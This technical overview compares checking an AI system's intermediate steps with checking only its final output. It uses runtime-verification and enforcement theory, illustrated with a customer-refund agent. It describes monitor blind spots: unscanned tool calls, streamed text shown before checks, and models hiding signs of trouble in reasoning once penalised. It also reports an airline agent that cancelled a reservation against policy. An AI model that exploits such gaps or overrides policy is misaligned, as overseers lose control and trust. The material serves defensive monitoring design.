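# Constraining the steps of AI generation versus checking only the final output

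## Where a safety check can sit in a run

Generative models and AI agents build their results in steps. A chatbot writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, an image generator removes noise from an image over dozens of passes, and an agent alternates between a model's decisions and actions in other software. To stop an unwanted result, such as a violent picture or a payment to the wrong person, a safety check can restrict or halt the steps during the run, or it can inspect the finished result before release. The choice affects how much harm gets through and how much harmless work gets stopped. Ordinary software poses the same problem, and a branch of computer science called runtime verification has studied since the early 2000s what an observer can conclude from watching a program run.

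### How three kinds of system produce output

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program draws token x_{i+1} from this distribution, p(· | x_1, …, x_i), appends it and runs the model again, so a response of n tokens takes n runs. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that the model never revises a token it has emitted, so an early error stays in the text and affects everything after it. The model can still write a correction later in the text.

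A diffusion model, the usual design for generating images, has a whole canvas from the start, filled with random noise. In training, developers take a clean image x_0 and mix in noise ε, so that at noise level t the image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) towards 0 (almost all noise). The model learns to predict the noise in such a mixture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each pass until a picture remains. Many current systems do all this on a compressed numerical version of the image and convert it to pixels only at the end, so midway through there is nothing to look at unless someone does the conversion early.

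Halfway through a text response, half of the text is in its final form, whereas an image at the same stage is a rough draft of the whole picture, with no part final. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers built for finished images do little better than random guessing on the noisy intermediate ones. Checking an image midway therefore requires a method suited to these drafts.

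*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that reads an image generator's internal activations at passes 5, 10 and 15 of a 50-pass run. It decides once, after pass 15, whether to stop the run. A flagged run skips the remaining 35 passes, while an accepted run continues exactly as it would have without the check. At a threshold that wrongly stops 5% of harmless prompts, the check caught an average of 92% to 96% of prompts for nudity or violence, depending on the generator.

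Some text models now use diffusion. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, Google's Gemma Diffusion writes text in blocks of 256 tokens and can revise any token in a block before moving on to the next. A bad word that appears before a block is finished may therefore be one the model is about to replace.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "issue a refund on order 123". A surrounding program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next message or call. ReAct, a method from 2022, interleaves reasoning and action in this way. *Think Before You Act* (2026) notes that a chance to revise does not by itself ensure that a consequential tool call complies with policy before it executes.

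Many of an agent's steps only look something up, but others change things outside the model. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a study of airline and retail service agents, Im (2026) calls the moment when the database changes the "commit". A system can hold back half a sentence or a blurred draft until it is released, but a commit in the middle of a run has already taken effect by the time a final check runs.

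### Traces, monitors and gates

The *trace* of a run is the ordered sequence of steps it produces, which may be tokens of text, denoising states of an image, or actions of an agent. A *prefix* is the part of the trace produced so far. An *endpoint filter* checks the finished output or final state once, before it is released or accepted. A *path constraint* is a rule that blocks, alters or halts intermediate steps.

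A *monitor* reads the prefix of a run and returns a verdict of violated, satisfied or inconclusive. Bollig (2026) writes these as false, true and a question mark in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*. The verdict should be inconclusive as long as the observations fit both a run that meets the requirement and a run that breaks it. Bollig also stresses that a monitor typically observes only some of what happens. For instance, a monitor that reads an agent's conversation may have no access to the database.

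A monitor can stop a step only if its verdict has a consequence. For agents, the most common consequence is a *gate*, a point where a proposed step waits for the monitor's verdict. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a loop that works this way. The agent proposes an action, and the program submits it to the monitor with the context and the policies. If the verdict permits the action, the program executes it and records what happened. If not, the program adds the rejected proposal and the visible feedback to the agent's context, the agent proposes something else, and the cycle repeats until a budget of checks runs out.

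A gate can also require a person's approval. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent with a tool for cancelling orders. When the model calls the tool, the run records a request for approval and pauses. The developer can store the paused run and resume it from the same point once someone has decided.

A safety check's position in a run determines which steps it can block, and an action can bypass even a sound check by taking a path the check doesn't cover. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets developers put checks on the user's input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output. Its documentation gives the example of an agent that is checked for violence only at input and output, so its tool calls go unscanned. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and identifies which of them each of eight check placements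 covers.

### Generation, release and judgement

The system generates a step and then releases it, meaning the step reaches a user or takes effect in the world. At some point, a person or a program also judges the step. This check prevents exposure only if it happens before the release. It can happen after generation ends, as long as the step has not yet been released.

With text, the developer can choose whether to show output before the safety checks finish. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default in which the user sees nothing until every check has finished. This is a pure endpoint filter, so nobody sees text that fails it. Because users have to wait, developers often stream responses instead, showing tokens as the model produces them. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) describes how streaming lets parts of the response reach the user before any monitor has processed them.

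Other checks fall in between and run while the response is streaming. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* offers a synchronous mode, which holds back each chunk of text until a scan has cleared it, and an asynchronous mode, which sends chunks at once and scans them in the background. In asynchronous mode, inappropriate text may appear before the scan detects it and blocks the rest. That mode also can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user may already have read it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers classifiers that end a response partway through, and its sample output shows a fragment of text followed by a refusal notice. If a user appears to be violating OpenAI's policies, OpenAI may hold the stream while it runs extra checks, and no tokens appear if those checks fail.

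In research on moderation, *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) separates "full detection", which reads the complete response, from "partial detection", which reads an unfinished one. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) puts most deployed guardrails in the first group. These terms describe how much of the response the check reads, but not whether the user has been reading it as it is generated.

Actions leave less room for a check, because an action takes effect when it is executed. In one of the episodes that Im recorded, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Comparing the final database with the correct one catches the error, but a language model that judges the transcript passes the episode. An agent's run therefore leaves both a conversation and a final state to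 check, and the two checks can disagree. Neither check could have prevented the cancellation, because both came after it had taken effect.

Release can also take time, and an output that was correctly judged safe can become unsafe if the world changes in the meantime. *CSF* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a humanoid robot whose software drafts a movement before the robot performs it. A filter corrects the draft while the generator is still refining it, which makes the filter a path constraint that alters steps. The filter acts again while the robot performs the movement. If a person comes into view after the robot has begun to throw a punch at an object, the filter cannot undo the part already performed, but it redirects the rest.

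### A refund agent

A small example brings these pieces together. A shop runs a customer-service agent with tools to look up orders, check a customer's identity, issue refunds and send messages. Each tool call counts as one step. An ordinary trace has four:

1. Look up the order.
2. Check the customer's identity.
3. Issue the refund.
4. Send the customer a confirmation.

Steps 1 and 2 are a lookup and an identity check, so no money moves until step 3 commits the refund. The shop could check steps 1 and 2 before allowing the refund tool to run. It could also inspect the closing message or the account records when the run ends, but by then the customer would already have the money.

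The shop can also queue refunds and pay them only after the run has passed inspection, which lets an endpoint filter stop a bad refund before it is paid. The confirmation in step 4 then has to describe a refund that the shop has not yet paid, which is awkward but workable. Queuing doesn't work for actions whose results the agent needs to choose its next step, such as an identity check.

The shop sets four requirements:

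- The agent issues no refund before it has checked the customer's identity.
- The agent eventually confirms every refund to the customer.
- The agent confirms every refund within five steps of issuing it.
- Refund decisions do not differ by customer group.

All four rules could appear on the same page of a staff manual. Suppose a supervisor pauses a run just after step 3 to check which rules the agent has broken, which it has met, and which are still open. The supervisor will need a different kind of evidence for each, though there is little sign of this in the manual's wording.

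### Three positions

The endpoint position is that developers should judge the finished output or final state and let the system choose how to reach it, because the steps can only be judged by what they add up to. The path position is that developers should constrain the intermediate steps, because some harm happens before the end and no later check can undo it. A third position is that overseers should read the reasoning many models write out before they answer or act, and look for signs of trouble, but never penalise it. A model penalised for its reasoning may learn to leave out those signs without changing its behaviour.

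A developer can combine these, and the commercial tools above let customers place checks both midway and at the end. The positions still lead to different choices when effort or waiting time is limited, and much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how early harm shows. If a dangerous answer and a harmless one open with the same paragraph, a check on that paragraph cannot distinguish them, so any decision made before more text appears is a guess.

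Blocking a model's preferred token or tool call also affects everything it does afterward. The model may do worse work or reach the same harm by another route. The effect can also be good. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which checks on an agent's actions raised its success rate by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted the data.

People who favor checking only the final state have to show that it records what went wrong along the way. A refund that the agent paid before the identity check may leave the same balance as one it paid afterwards. People who favor checking each step have to show that those checks make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that most existing systems verify single actions and that none reliably extends this to the safety of a whole task at scale. The third position depends on whether the model's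 written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and on how much pressure it takes to make that reasoning unreliable. It is unclear whether a check on one conversation could ever be enough for the shop's fourth requirement, wherever in the run it sits.

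## What can be concluded from an unfinished run

A supervisor who pauses the refund agent after step 3 has seen only a prefix of the run and does not know how it will continue. Three steps are enough to settle whether the run follows some of the shop's rules, but no prefix, however long, could settle others. Computer scientists worked out this distinction long before such agents existed, mostly for programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. Some of the conclusions are different for a chatbot's response because it ends.

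### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's example, a producer process puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another process takes them out. One safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer, and one liveness property is that the program terminates.

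The term "safety property" is unrelated to harm here. "The agent never uses a semicolon" is a safety property and "The agent eventually warns the customer about the recall" is a liveness property, even though only violating the second could hurt someone.

The formal definition of liveness came from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who set it beside a formal definition of safety. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀ s₁ s₂ …, and treat a program that stops as one that repeats its last state forever. A property P is simply a set of runs, the acceptable ones. Write σ_i for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if

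for every run σ not in P, there is an i such that, for every continuation β, the run σ_i β is not in P.

In other words, every run that breaks the rule contains a point after which nothing can repair it. The prefix up to that point is a *bad prefix*. P is a liveness property if

for every finite prefix α, there is a continuation β such that the run αβ is in P.

So no prefix is ever beyond rescue. Alpern and Schneider attach a line from Cicero to this definition: "While there's life there's hope."

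Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property, and are themselves neither. One example is "the agent checks the customer's identity at some point, and issues no refund before then". Here "no refund before the check" is a safety property, and "the check eventually happens" is a liveness property. The whole requirement isn't a liveness property, because a refund at step 1 violates it permanently. It isn't a safety property either, because an agent that chats forever without checking violates it, but at no identifiable moment.

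Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits this way, into the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. The argument is short:

1. Take any property P. Let C be the set of runs whose every prefix still has some continuation in P. C is a safety property, because a run outside C has a prefix with no continuation in P, and no run that starts with that prefix can be in C.
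2. Let L contain every run except those that are in C but not in P. The runs in both C and L are then exactly the runs in P.
3. L is a liveness property. If it were not, some prefix would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be in C but not in P. But a run is in C only if each of its prefixes has a continuation in P, and this prefix has none.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a different, computer-checked proof of the theorem in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*.

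Midway through a run, a monitor can therefore often catch breaches of only one of the rule's two parts. That part is C, which forbids exactly the prefixes that cannot be extended to satisfy P. Finding it takes some care because the split is not unique. Alpern and Schneider also show that, as long as the program has more than one possible state, any property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. A badly chosen split can thus hide the part that a monitor could have enforced.

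### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A monitor's three verdicts get an exact meaning from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Given a prefix and a requirement, the verdict is

- *violated* if no continuation meets the requirement (a bad prefix),
- *satisfied* if every continuation meets it (a good prefix), and
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts misleads its users. One of their examples is the rule that a program must start no new thread before an initialisation routine has run. Before either event, both "true" and "false" would be wrong, because the program hasn't broken the rule but still may. The shop's identity rule has the same form. If a run serves one customer, the verdict after step 1 is "inconclusive". A refund at that point would change it to "violated", while an identity check would change it to "satisfied",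 whatever the agent does afterwards.

Bollig proves that once a monitor returns "violated" or "satisfied", no further observation can change the verdict, so the monitor can be switched off. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure for turning a formula into a monitor that reports each violation at the earliest step after which no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula.

*Co-safety* is the counterpart of safety. Every run that meets a co-safety requirement has a good prefix. "The agent eventually greets the customer" is an example, because once the agent has greeted the customer, the requirement is met however the run continues.

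A prefix is *ugly* if no further steps can make it good or bad, so the monitor returns inconclusive forever. A requirement is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, meaning that every prefix u has a finite continuation v such that uv is good or bad. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, credits Pnueli and Zaks (2006) with the first formal version of this idea.

Bollig's lecture notes classify eight small formulas, put into words below. The letters p and r stand for statements that are true or false at each step, and runs never end.

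| Requirement | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always p | yes | no | yes |
| Eventually p | no | yes | yes |
| p at the next step | yes | yes | yes |
| r eventually, and p at every step until then | no | yes | yes |
| Eventually p, or always r | no | no | yes |
| p infinitely often | no | no | no |
| From some point on, always p | no | no | no |
| p at the next step, or p infinitely often | no | no | no |

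Every safety property is monitorable. If a prefix is already bad, or if every continuation of it meets the requirement, the monitor can give a verdict immediately. Otherwise, some continuation breaks the requirement, and by the definition of safety it does so at a finite point. Extending the prefix along that continuation to that point gives a bad prefix.

The rule "the agent eventually answers every request" has no bad prefixes, because whatever has happened so far, the agent could still answer all outstanding requests and every later one. It has no good prefixes either, because the agent could always receive another request and ignore it forever. Every prefix, including the empty one, is therefore ugly, and a monitor for this rule would always return "inconclusive".

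For the property in the last row of the table, the monitor can reach a verdict only at the next step. If p holds there, the verdict is "satisfied". If it doesn't, the remaining requirement is "p infinitely often", and the monitor will never reach a verdict.

"Eventually p, or always r" is monitorable although it is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. The definition requires only that a verdict still be possible after any prefix, and p could always happen next and satisfy the property. A monitor can therefore confirm that a run satisfies the property, but it can never detect a violation, because even after r has failed, no finite prefix can show that p will never happen. The same is true of plain "eventually p". Someone who wants to catch violations should therefore ask which verdicts are possible, not just whether the property is monitorable. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) point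 out in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that the field has several competing definitions of monitorability.

Rules that no monitor can decide are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues ran their procedure on 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications that engineers had written for real systems. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always returned "inconclusive". The other 54 were all monitorable, and almost all of their monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions each in total. According to Bollig, deciding whether a formula is monitorable is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any fast method to work in every case.

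### The supervisor's answers

The supervisor can now go through the shop's rules with the prefix "look up, check identity, refund".

The agent has satisfied the rule against refunds before an identity check. The good prefix was complete at step 2, so the supervisor could have stopped checking this rule before the refund.

The rule that the agent eventually confirms every refund is a liveness property with the same form as "eventually answers every request". The verdict after step 3 is inconclusive. If runs never ended, it would stay inconclusive even after the confirmation in step 4, since the agent might issue a second refund and never confirm it. But the supervisor knows that the agent still has to message the customer after step 3 and no longer has to after step 4, and the inconclusive verdict doesn't record this difference. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by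 Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, splits the inconclusive verdict into "possibly violates" and "possibly conforms", depending roughly on whether the run would break the rule if it stopped there. The rule still can't be decided midway, but the split gives the supervisor a list of refunds the agent has yet to confirm.

The rule that the agent confirms every refund within five steps is a safety property. The agent issued the refund in step 3, so the confirmation is due by step 8. If steps 4 to 8 pass without one, the eight-step prefix is bad and the monitor can return violated while the run is still going. Without the deadline, no finite prefix could violate the rule, because the agent could still confirm the refund later.

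A deadline can be added in this way to any rule of the form "after a, eventually b", and this is probably the theory's most useful technique for someone writing policies for agents. The new rule is stricter than the old one, so an agent that confirms a refund in step 9, after the deadline, satisfies the original rule but still triggers the alarm. With a shorter deadline, the monitor catches silent agents sooner but also stops more agents that are merely slow. The theory doesn't determine the right deadline, which has to be based on what the shop owes its customers.

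It also matters whether a deadline is measured in steps or in time. Bauer and colleagues observe that people who write "after three steps" usually mean three units of time, however many events happen in between, and they develop a timed version of their logic for such rules. If the refund agent hangs while waiting for another system, it takes no steps, so a five-step deadline never expires and the customer hears nothing. A ten-minute deadline would catch this, provided that a timer triggers the monitor even when nothing is happening.

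A single run can neither meet nor break the rule that refund decisions do not differ by customer group, because the rule concerns how runs compare with one another.

### Runs that end

Much of the theory so far assumes that runs go on forever. Amjad and colleagues stress the difference between a finite piece of an endless run, which is all anyone can observe of a server, and a run that is complete and finite. A language model's response is complete and finite, since the model normally ends it with a special marker. Most business tasks also take a finite but unknown number of steps, as Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) note in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*.

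Suppose a medical chatbot must include a warning about side effects somewhere in its answer. If the warning appears at token 120, the monitor can return "satisfied" at that point. If there is no warning after 300 tokens, the verdict is inconclusive, because the warning could still follow. The monitor can return "violated" only when the model emits the end marker, because nothing can follow and the prefix has become bad. An endpoint filter therefore detects a missing warning as early as a monitor that reads every token.

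At the end marker, an observer who has seen the whole trace can give a definite verdict on every precise requirement on that trace, including those that no unfinished run could settle, because no continuation is left. Gianola and colleagues note that, on finite traces, "from some point on, always p" just means that p holds at the last step. "p infinitely often", read as "at every step, p still holds then or later", means the same. Either formula therefore changes meaning when copied from a server's specification into a chatbot's. For runs that end, the distinction between safety and liveness affects only when a verdict can be reached.

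Some safety properties can be violated only at the end of a run, so the distinction between safety and liveness doesn't match the distinction between checking midway and checking at the end. One of Lamport's original examples of a safety property is *partial correctness*, which means that a program that starts with correct input can't stop unless it has produced the correct output. A program can violate this property only by stopping with a wrong answer. Much of what endpoint filters check has this form. For example, "The agent never finishes with an unbalanced account" is a safety property that allows the agent to unbalance the account any number of times before it finishes.

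A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict before the output ends by checking which continuations are still possible. If the chatbot's answers may have at most 500 tokens and the shortest acceptable warning takes 20, an answer that reaches token 481 without having begun a warning no longer has room for one. Gianola and colleagues give the example of an agent that shops for concert tickets. The agent must always bookmark the cheapest ticket it has seen for the right concert, and its owner wants to know whether it will end up with a particular ticket that costs 100 euros. A monitor that checks only the steps so far may detect a failure only at the end, when the bookmark points to another ticket. An *anticipatory* monitor, which considers all possible continuations, returns violated as soon as the agent bookmarks a ticket for less than 100 euros, because the agent's rule forbids it to go back to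 the more expensive one.

Once the rules involve numbers and simple arithmetic, no procedure can produce these verdicts in every case, but Gianola and colleagues identify restricted classes of rules for which one can.

An agent with no limit on its steps may never finish, so an unfinished run cannot show that the agent has failed to do something it must eventually do. A cap on steps or running time solves this by setting a deadline for every such requirement.

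### Faults that the monitor can't see

So far, the monitor has had full access to every step. A monitor without access to the database can detect a fault there only through its later effects, if at all. The study of *diagnosis* asks whether an observer who can't see a fault will eventually be able to infer that it happened.

Bollig compares four small systems. In all of them, the observer can see a normal signal but never the fault itself. In some, the observer can also see a recovery signal. A run without a fault shows the normal signal at every step.

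- In system S₁, the recovery signal starts two steps after the fault and continues forever. The observer always learns of the fault, with a delay of two steps.
- In S₂, the system shows the normal signal after the fault just as before. Runs with and without a fault look identical, and the observer never learns of it.
- In S₃, the normal signal is missing at the step where the fault happens, and is back at the next step. An observer who keeps count of the steps notices the gap at once.
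- In S₄, the recovery signal always comes after a fault, but any number of normal steps may come first.

In S₄, the observer is certain to detect every fault eventually, but there is no upper limit on how long this can take. Suppose the refund agent sometimes pays the wrong account and the customer always complains eventually. A monitor that reads the conversation will detect every misdirected payment, but there is no guarantee that it will do so within a day or even a year. Detection is also guaranteed only if the run continues. If the monitor stops reading when the chat closes, it will miss the fault whenever the complaint arrives after that.

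Bollig expresses the weaker guarantee as a formula: whenever the fault happens, the monitor will at some later point know that it has happened. The stronger guarantee replaces "at some later point" with "after D steps", for a fixed number D. This is like the deadline in the refund rules, but it applies to what the monitor knows instead of what the agent does. S₁ and S₃ meet the stronger guarantee, while S₄ meets only the weaker one. Anyone buying a monitoring product because it "detects all misdirected payments" should ask which guarantee the seller means.

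A monitor that is given facts about the system can also conclude more than its observations alone would support. In another of Bollig's examples, every run contains exactly one special event, which is either an error or a recovery. Once the recovery occurs, the monitor can confirm that no error will ever occur, which it could never do midway through a run of an arbitrary system. Similarly, if the shop sets up the refund tool to work only once per run, the monitor can return satisfied for the rule about confirming every refund after the confirmation in step 4, without waiting for the run to end.

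Endpoint filters also cannot judge some requirements. The claim that every requirement has a verdict at the end assumed an observer who had seen the whole trace, but a filter that checks only the final account balance does not have that information.

### From exact rules to estimates of harm

A monitor for the refund rules needs to recognise refunds, identity checks and confirmations, and it can identify most of these from the names of the tool calls. The log may still be faulty. Ferguson and colleagues mention spacecraft messages that arrive out of order and drones that lose some of their telemetry. They distinguish four ways observations can be distorted between a system and its monitor: an observation may appear twice, go missing, swap places with its neighbour, or change into a different one. They then ask which requirements are immune to which distortions.

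Errors in the log affect the shop's rules differently. If the neighbouring entries for an identity check and a refund swap places, a refund that followed the check looks like a violation, and one issued before the check can look proper. Swapped or repeated entries don't affect a rule such as "the agent never issues a refund", but a lost entry can hide a refund that broke it. Repeated entries do affect the five-step deadline, since they use up the five steps too early and cause a false alarm. A changed entry can cause a monitor to give the wrong result for any of these rules.

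Chat moderation is harder because its central predicate is "harmful", which no log records. A classifier, usually another neural network, estimates it from the text. One can treat a wrong label as the fourth distortion, in which one observation changes into another. But Ferguson and colleagues define their distortions as lists of what can happen, without probabilities. If any label might be wrong, any sequence of labels might have come from a harmless run, so strictly speaking the verdict is always inconclusive. Developers need the classifier's error rates to conclude anything more.

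Error rates add up over a run. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless prefix with probability a, and the system stops at the first flag. If the errors at n checks were independent, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a harmless run would be

1 − (1 − a)^n

With a = 0.1% and independent errors, checking at each of 500 tokens would stop about 39% of harmless runs, while a single check at the end with the same error rate would stop 0.1%. Real errors are far from independent, because the text after 200 tokens is nearly the same as the text after 201, so the true figure is below 39%, though it can't be lower than the rate for any one of the checks alone. A harmful run also has to get past 500 checks instead of one, so a developer who moves from one check to many at the same threshold accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

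The classifier's score also means something different from a monitor's verdict. A verdict of "violated" covers every possible continuation, so it never needs revising. A score of 0.9 for "harmful" usually describes only the text so far, and it may fall if, for example, a paragraph that reads as a threat turns out to be a line in a play. But working instructions for making a nerve agent remain harmful whatever the model adds afterwards. So whether "the response is not harmful" behaves like a safety property depends on the harm in question. A developer who stops a response because of a high score is assuming that no continuation could make the text harmless.

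## What a monitor can prevent

If the refund agent pays a customer before checking their identity, a monitor can return "violated" at once, but the customer already has the money. To prevent the breach, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the refund before the agent issues it. Computer security researchers have worked out which requirements such a monitor can enforce. This depends mostly on how many steps it may hold back and for how long.

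### Monitors that can only halt a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most access control in operating systems work this way. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. His argument starts from the fact that the mechanism can base its decision only on the run so far.

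1. The mechanism sees one run, so its judgement can't depend on what happens in other runs. This already rules out the shop's requirement about customer groups.
2. It can't see the future, and the program may stop after any step. It therefore has to reject an unacceptable prefix even if some continuation would have made the run acceptable. Rejecting a prefix means rejecting all its continuations.
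3. It can reject a run only after finitely many steps.

Every run that the mechanism rejects therefore has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

A monitor can't enforce the rule that the agent eventually confirms every refund, because halting an agent that hasn't yet sent its confirmation only ensures that it never will. In a similar example from Schneider about online commerce, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken payment to do anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

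A monitor that works by halting the agent can guarantee a rule like "confirm every refund you issue" only by enforcing a stricter one, such as "never issue refunds." The stricter rule also denies refunds to customers who are owed money.

Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a list of permitted moves between states. Each step that the program is about to take serves as an input. If the current state has a move for that input, the program takes the step and the automaton changes state. If there is no such move, the mechanism terminates the program. His example forbids sending messages after reading a file. An automaton for "no refund before an identity check" needs two states:

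| Current state | Look up order | Check identity | Issue refund | Send message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked (start) | Unchecked | Checked | no move | Unchecked |
| Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |

Suppose the agent looks up an order and then calls the refund tool. The lookup leaves the automaton in "Unchecked", which has no move for a refund, so the run ends before any money moves. Two states are enough only if each run serves one customer. With several customers, the state has to list everyone whose identity the agent has checked. A daily limit on payments to each recipient needs a running total per recipient and day, a case that Ray (2026) analyses in *What Can Be Enforced?*

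Many agent systems let the agent propose another action after a refusal instead of ending the run. This is better for the customer, but it doesn't expand the set of rules the system can enforce. Ray proves that a gate in front of irreversible actions can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace a proposed action with another. *VIGIL*, a monitor for agents by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), reflects the same limit. It blocks a pending tool call that breaks a prohibition or whose precondition hasn't been met, but it checks obligations that depend on a later step only when the run ends.

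Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because the step that breaks this rule is a tick. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation contains a bad prefix that ends in a step the monitor can stop.

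The shop's ten-minute deadline for confirming a refund is therefore a safety property that a monitor can check but can't enforce by halting the agent. If the deadline is five steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before it takes a fifth step other than confirming the refund, though the customer still gets no confirmation.

### Monitors that can hold steps back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gave the monitor more options. Its *edit automaton* sits between the program and the outside world, where it can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions of its own. It lets an action through by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and it halts the program by suppressing everything from then on. The paper requires the monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and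 transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule comes out unchanged.

Suppression gives the monitor time. Take a run with a single refund, which the agent must eventually confirm:

1. The agent calls the refund tool. The monitor stores the call, pays nothing and reports back that the refund went through.
2. The agent sends the confirmation. The two actions together obey the rule, so the monitor now executes both in order.
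3. If the agent never sends a confirmation, the monitor never pays the refund.

The monitor enforces the requirement even though it isn't a safety property. Ray uses nearly the same pair of actions to show why a gate can't enforce such a requirement. Once the gate lets the payment through, nobody can retract it even if no confirmation follows, but blocking the payment would spoil a run in which the confirmation was about to follow.

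Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every *infinite renewal property* that meets two conditions: an algorithm can check it on finite runs, and the empty run satisfies it. A property P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

σ is in P exactly when infinitely many finite prefixes of σ are in P.

This matches how the monitor works. It releases the stored actions whenever the run so far is acceptable. If that happens infinitely often, the monitor eventually releases every action. Otherwise, the output ends at the last acceptable prefix. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties, and some that are neither, such as the rule that a run consist of complete, valid transactions. Edit automata can enforce little outside this class. The exceptions are cases in which only one acceptable continuation remains and the monitor can carry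 it out alone.

An agent that serves customers forever can fall outside the class. It might issue refund A, then refund B, confirm A, issue C, confirm B, and so on. It confirms every refund, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so the monitor can never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that open and close resources. The shop could hold each refund separately, but it would then execute the actions in a different order from the agent's.

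### The endpoint filter as full withholding

This difficulty disappears if every run ends, because every property is then an infinite renewal property. An edit automaton can therefore enforce any rule that the empty run satisfies and that an algorithm can check on a complete run. An endpoint filter is the simplest automaton of this kind. It suppresses every step until the end, checks the whole run, and then releases all the steps or none.

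The condition about the empty run matters because a filter that discards an answer leaves the user with none. For example, a filter on a medical chatbot can guarantee that no patient receives an answer about a drug without a warning about side effects, but it cannot guarantee that every patient who asks receives the warning.

Gates and endpoint filters are thus the two ends of one scale:

| Arrangement | What it holds back | Until | What it can enforce |
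|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The next step | The verdict on that step | Safety properties, if it can block the steps that violate them |
| Buffer | All steps since the last acceptable point | The run is acceptable again | Infinite renewal properties |
| Endpoint filter | The whole run | The run ends | Any checkable rule that the empty run satisfies |

AWS's synchronous streaming mode, which holds back one chunk of text at a time, falls between the gate and the endpoint filter. For text, the only drawback of moving down the table is a longer wait, because a model can write its second paragraph before anyone reads the first.

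Withholding an agent's actions, like queuing the shop's refunds, fails when the agent needs a result to choose its next step. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Ligatti and Reddy (2010) therefore modelled programs that need a result from every action before they continue. Their monitor must respond to each action before it receives the next, but it can change both actions and results, for instance by removing hidden files from a directory listing. Such monitors are stronger than ones that can only halt a program, but weaker than edit automata, which can postpone a decision indefinitely. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that they can still enforce all safety policies and some liveness policies.

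A tool-using agent is a program of this kind. An endpoint filter can cover its actions only if the agent works on a stand-in that returns realistic results, such as a copy of the database. This works for account records, but not when the agent needs an answer from a customer, who can't be copied.

### Blocking before a violation becomes unavoidable

The automaton for the identity rule blocks the step that would complete the bad prefix. Blocking that step is too late if an earlier step sets off events that the monitor can't stop. Suppose the shop may pay out at most €10,000 a day, and its payment provider carries out all refund orders at midnight and accepts no cancellations. At noon, the agent submits the order that takes the day's total to €12,000. The bad prefix is complete only at midnight, when the money leaves, but the monitor's last chance to prevent it was at noon.

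A *shield* is a monitor that blocks unsafe steps in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. In another example, a learning program controls the valve of a hot-water tank. The level must stay below 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

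If the program opens the valve at 94 litres and nobody draws water, the tank can gain 6 litres in three seconds and reach 100. Closing the valve sooner would break the rule about wear. The shield therefore acts seconds before any overflow, by preventing the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

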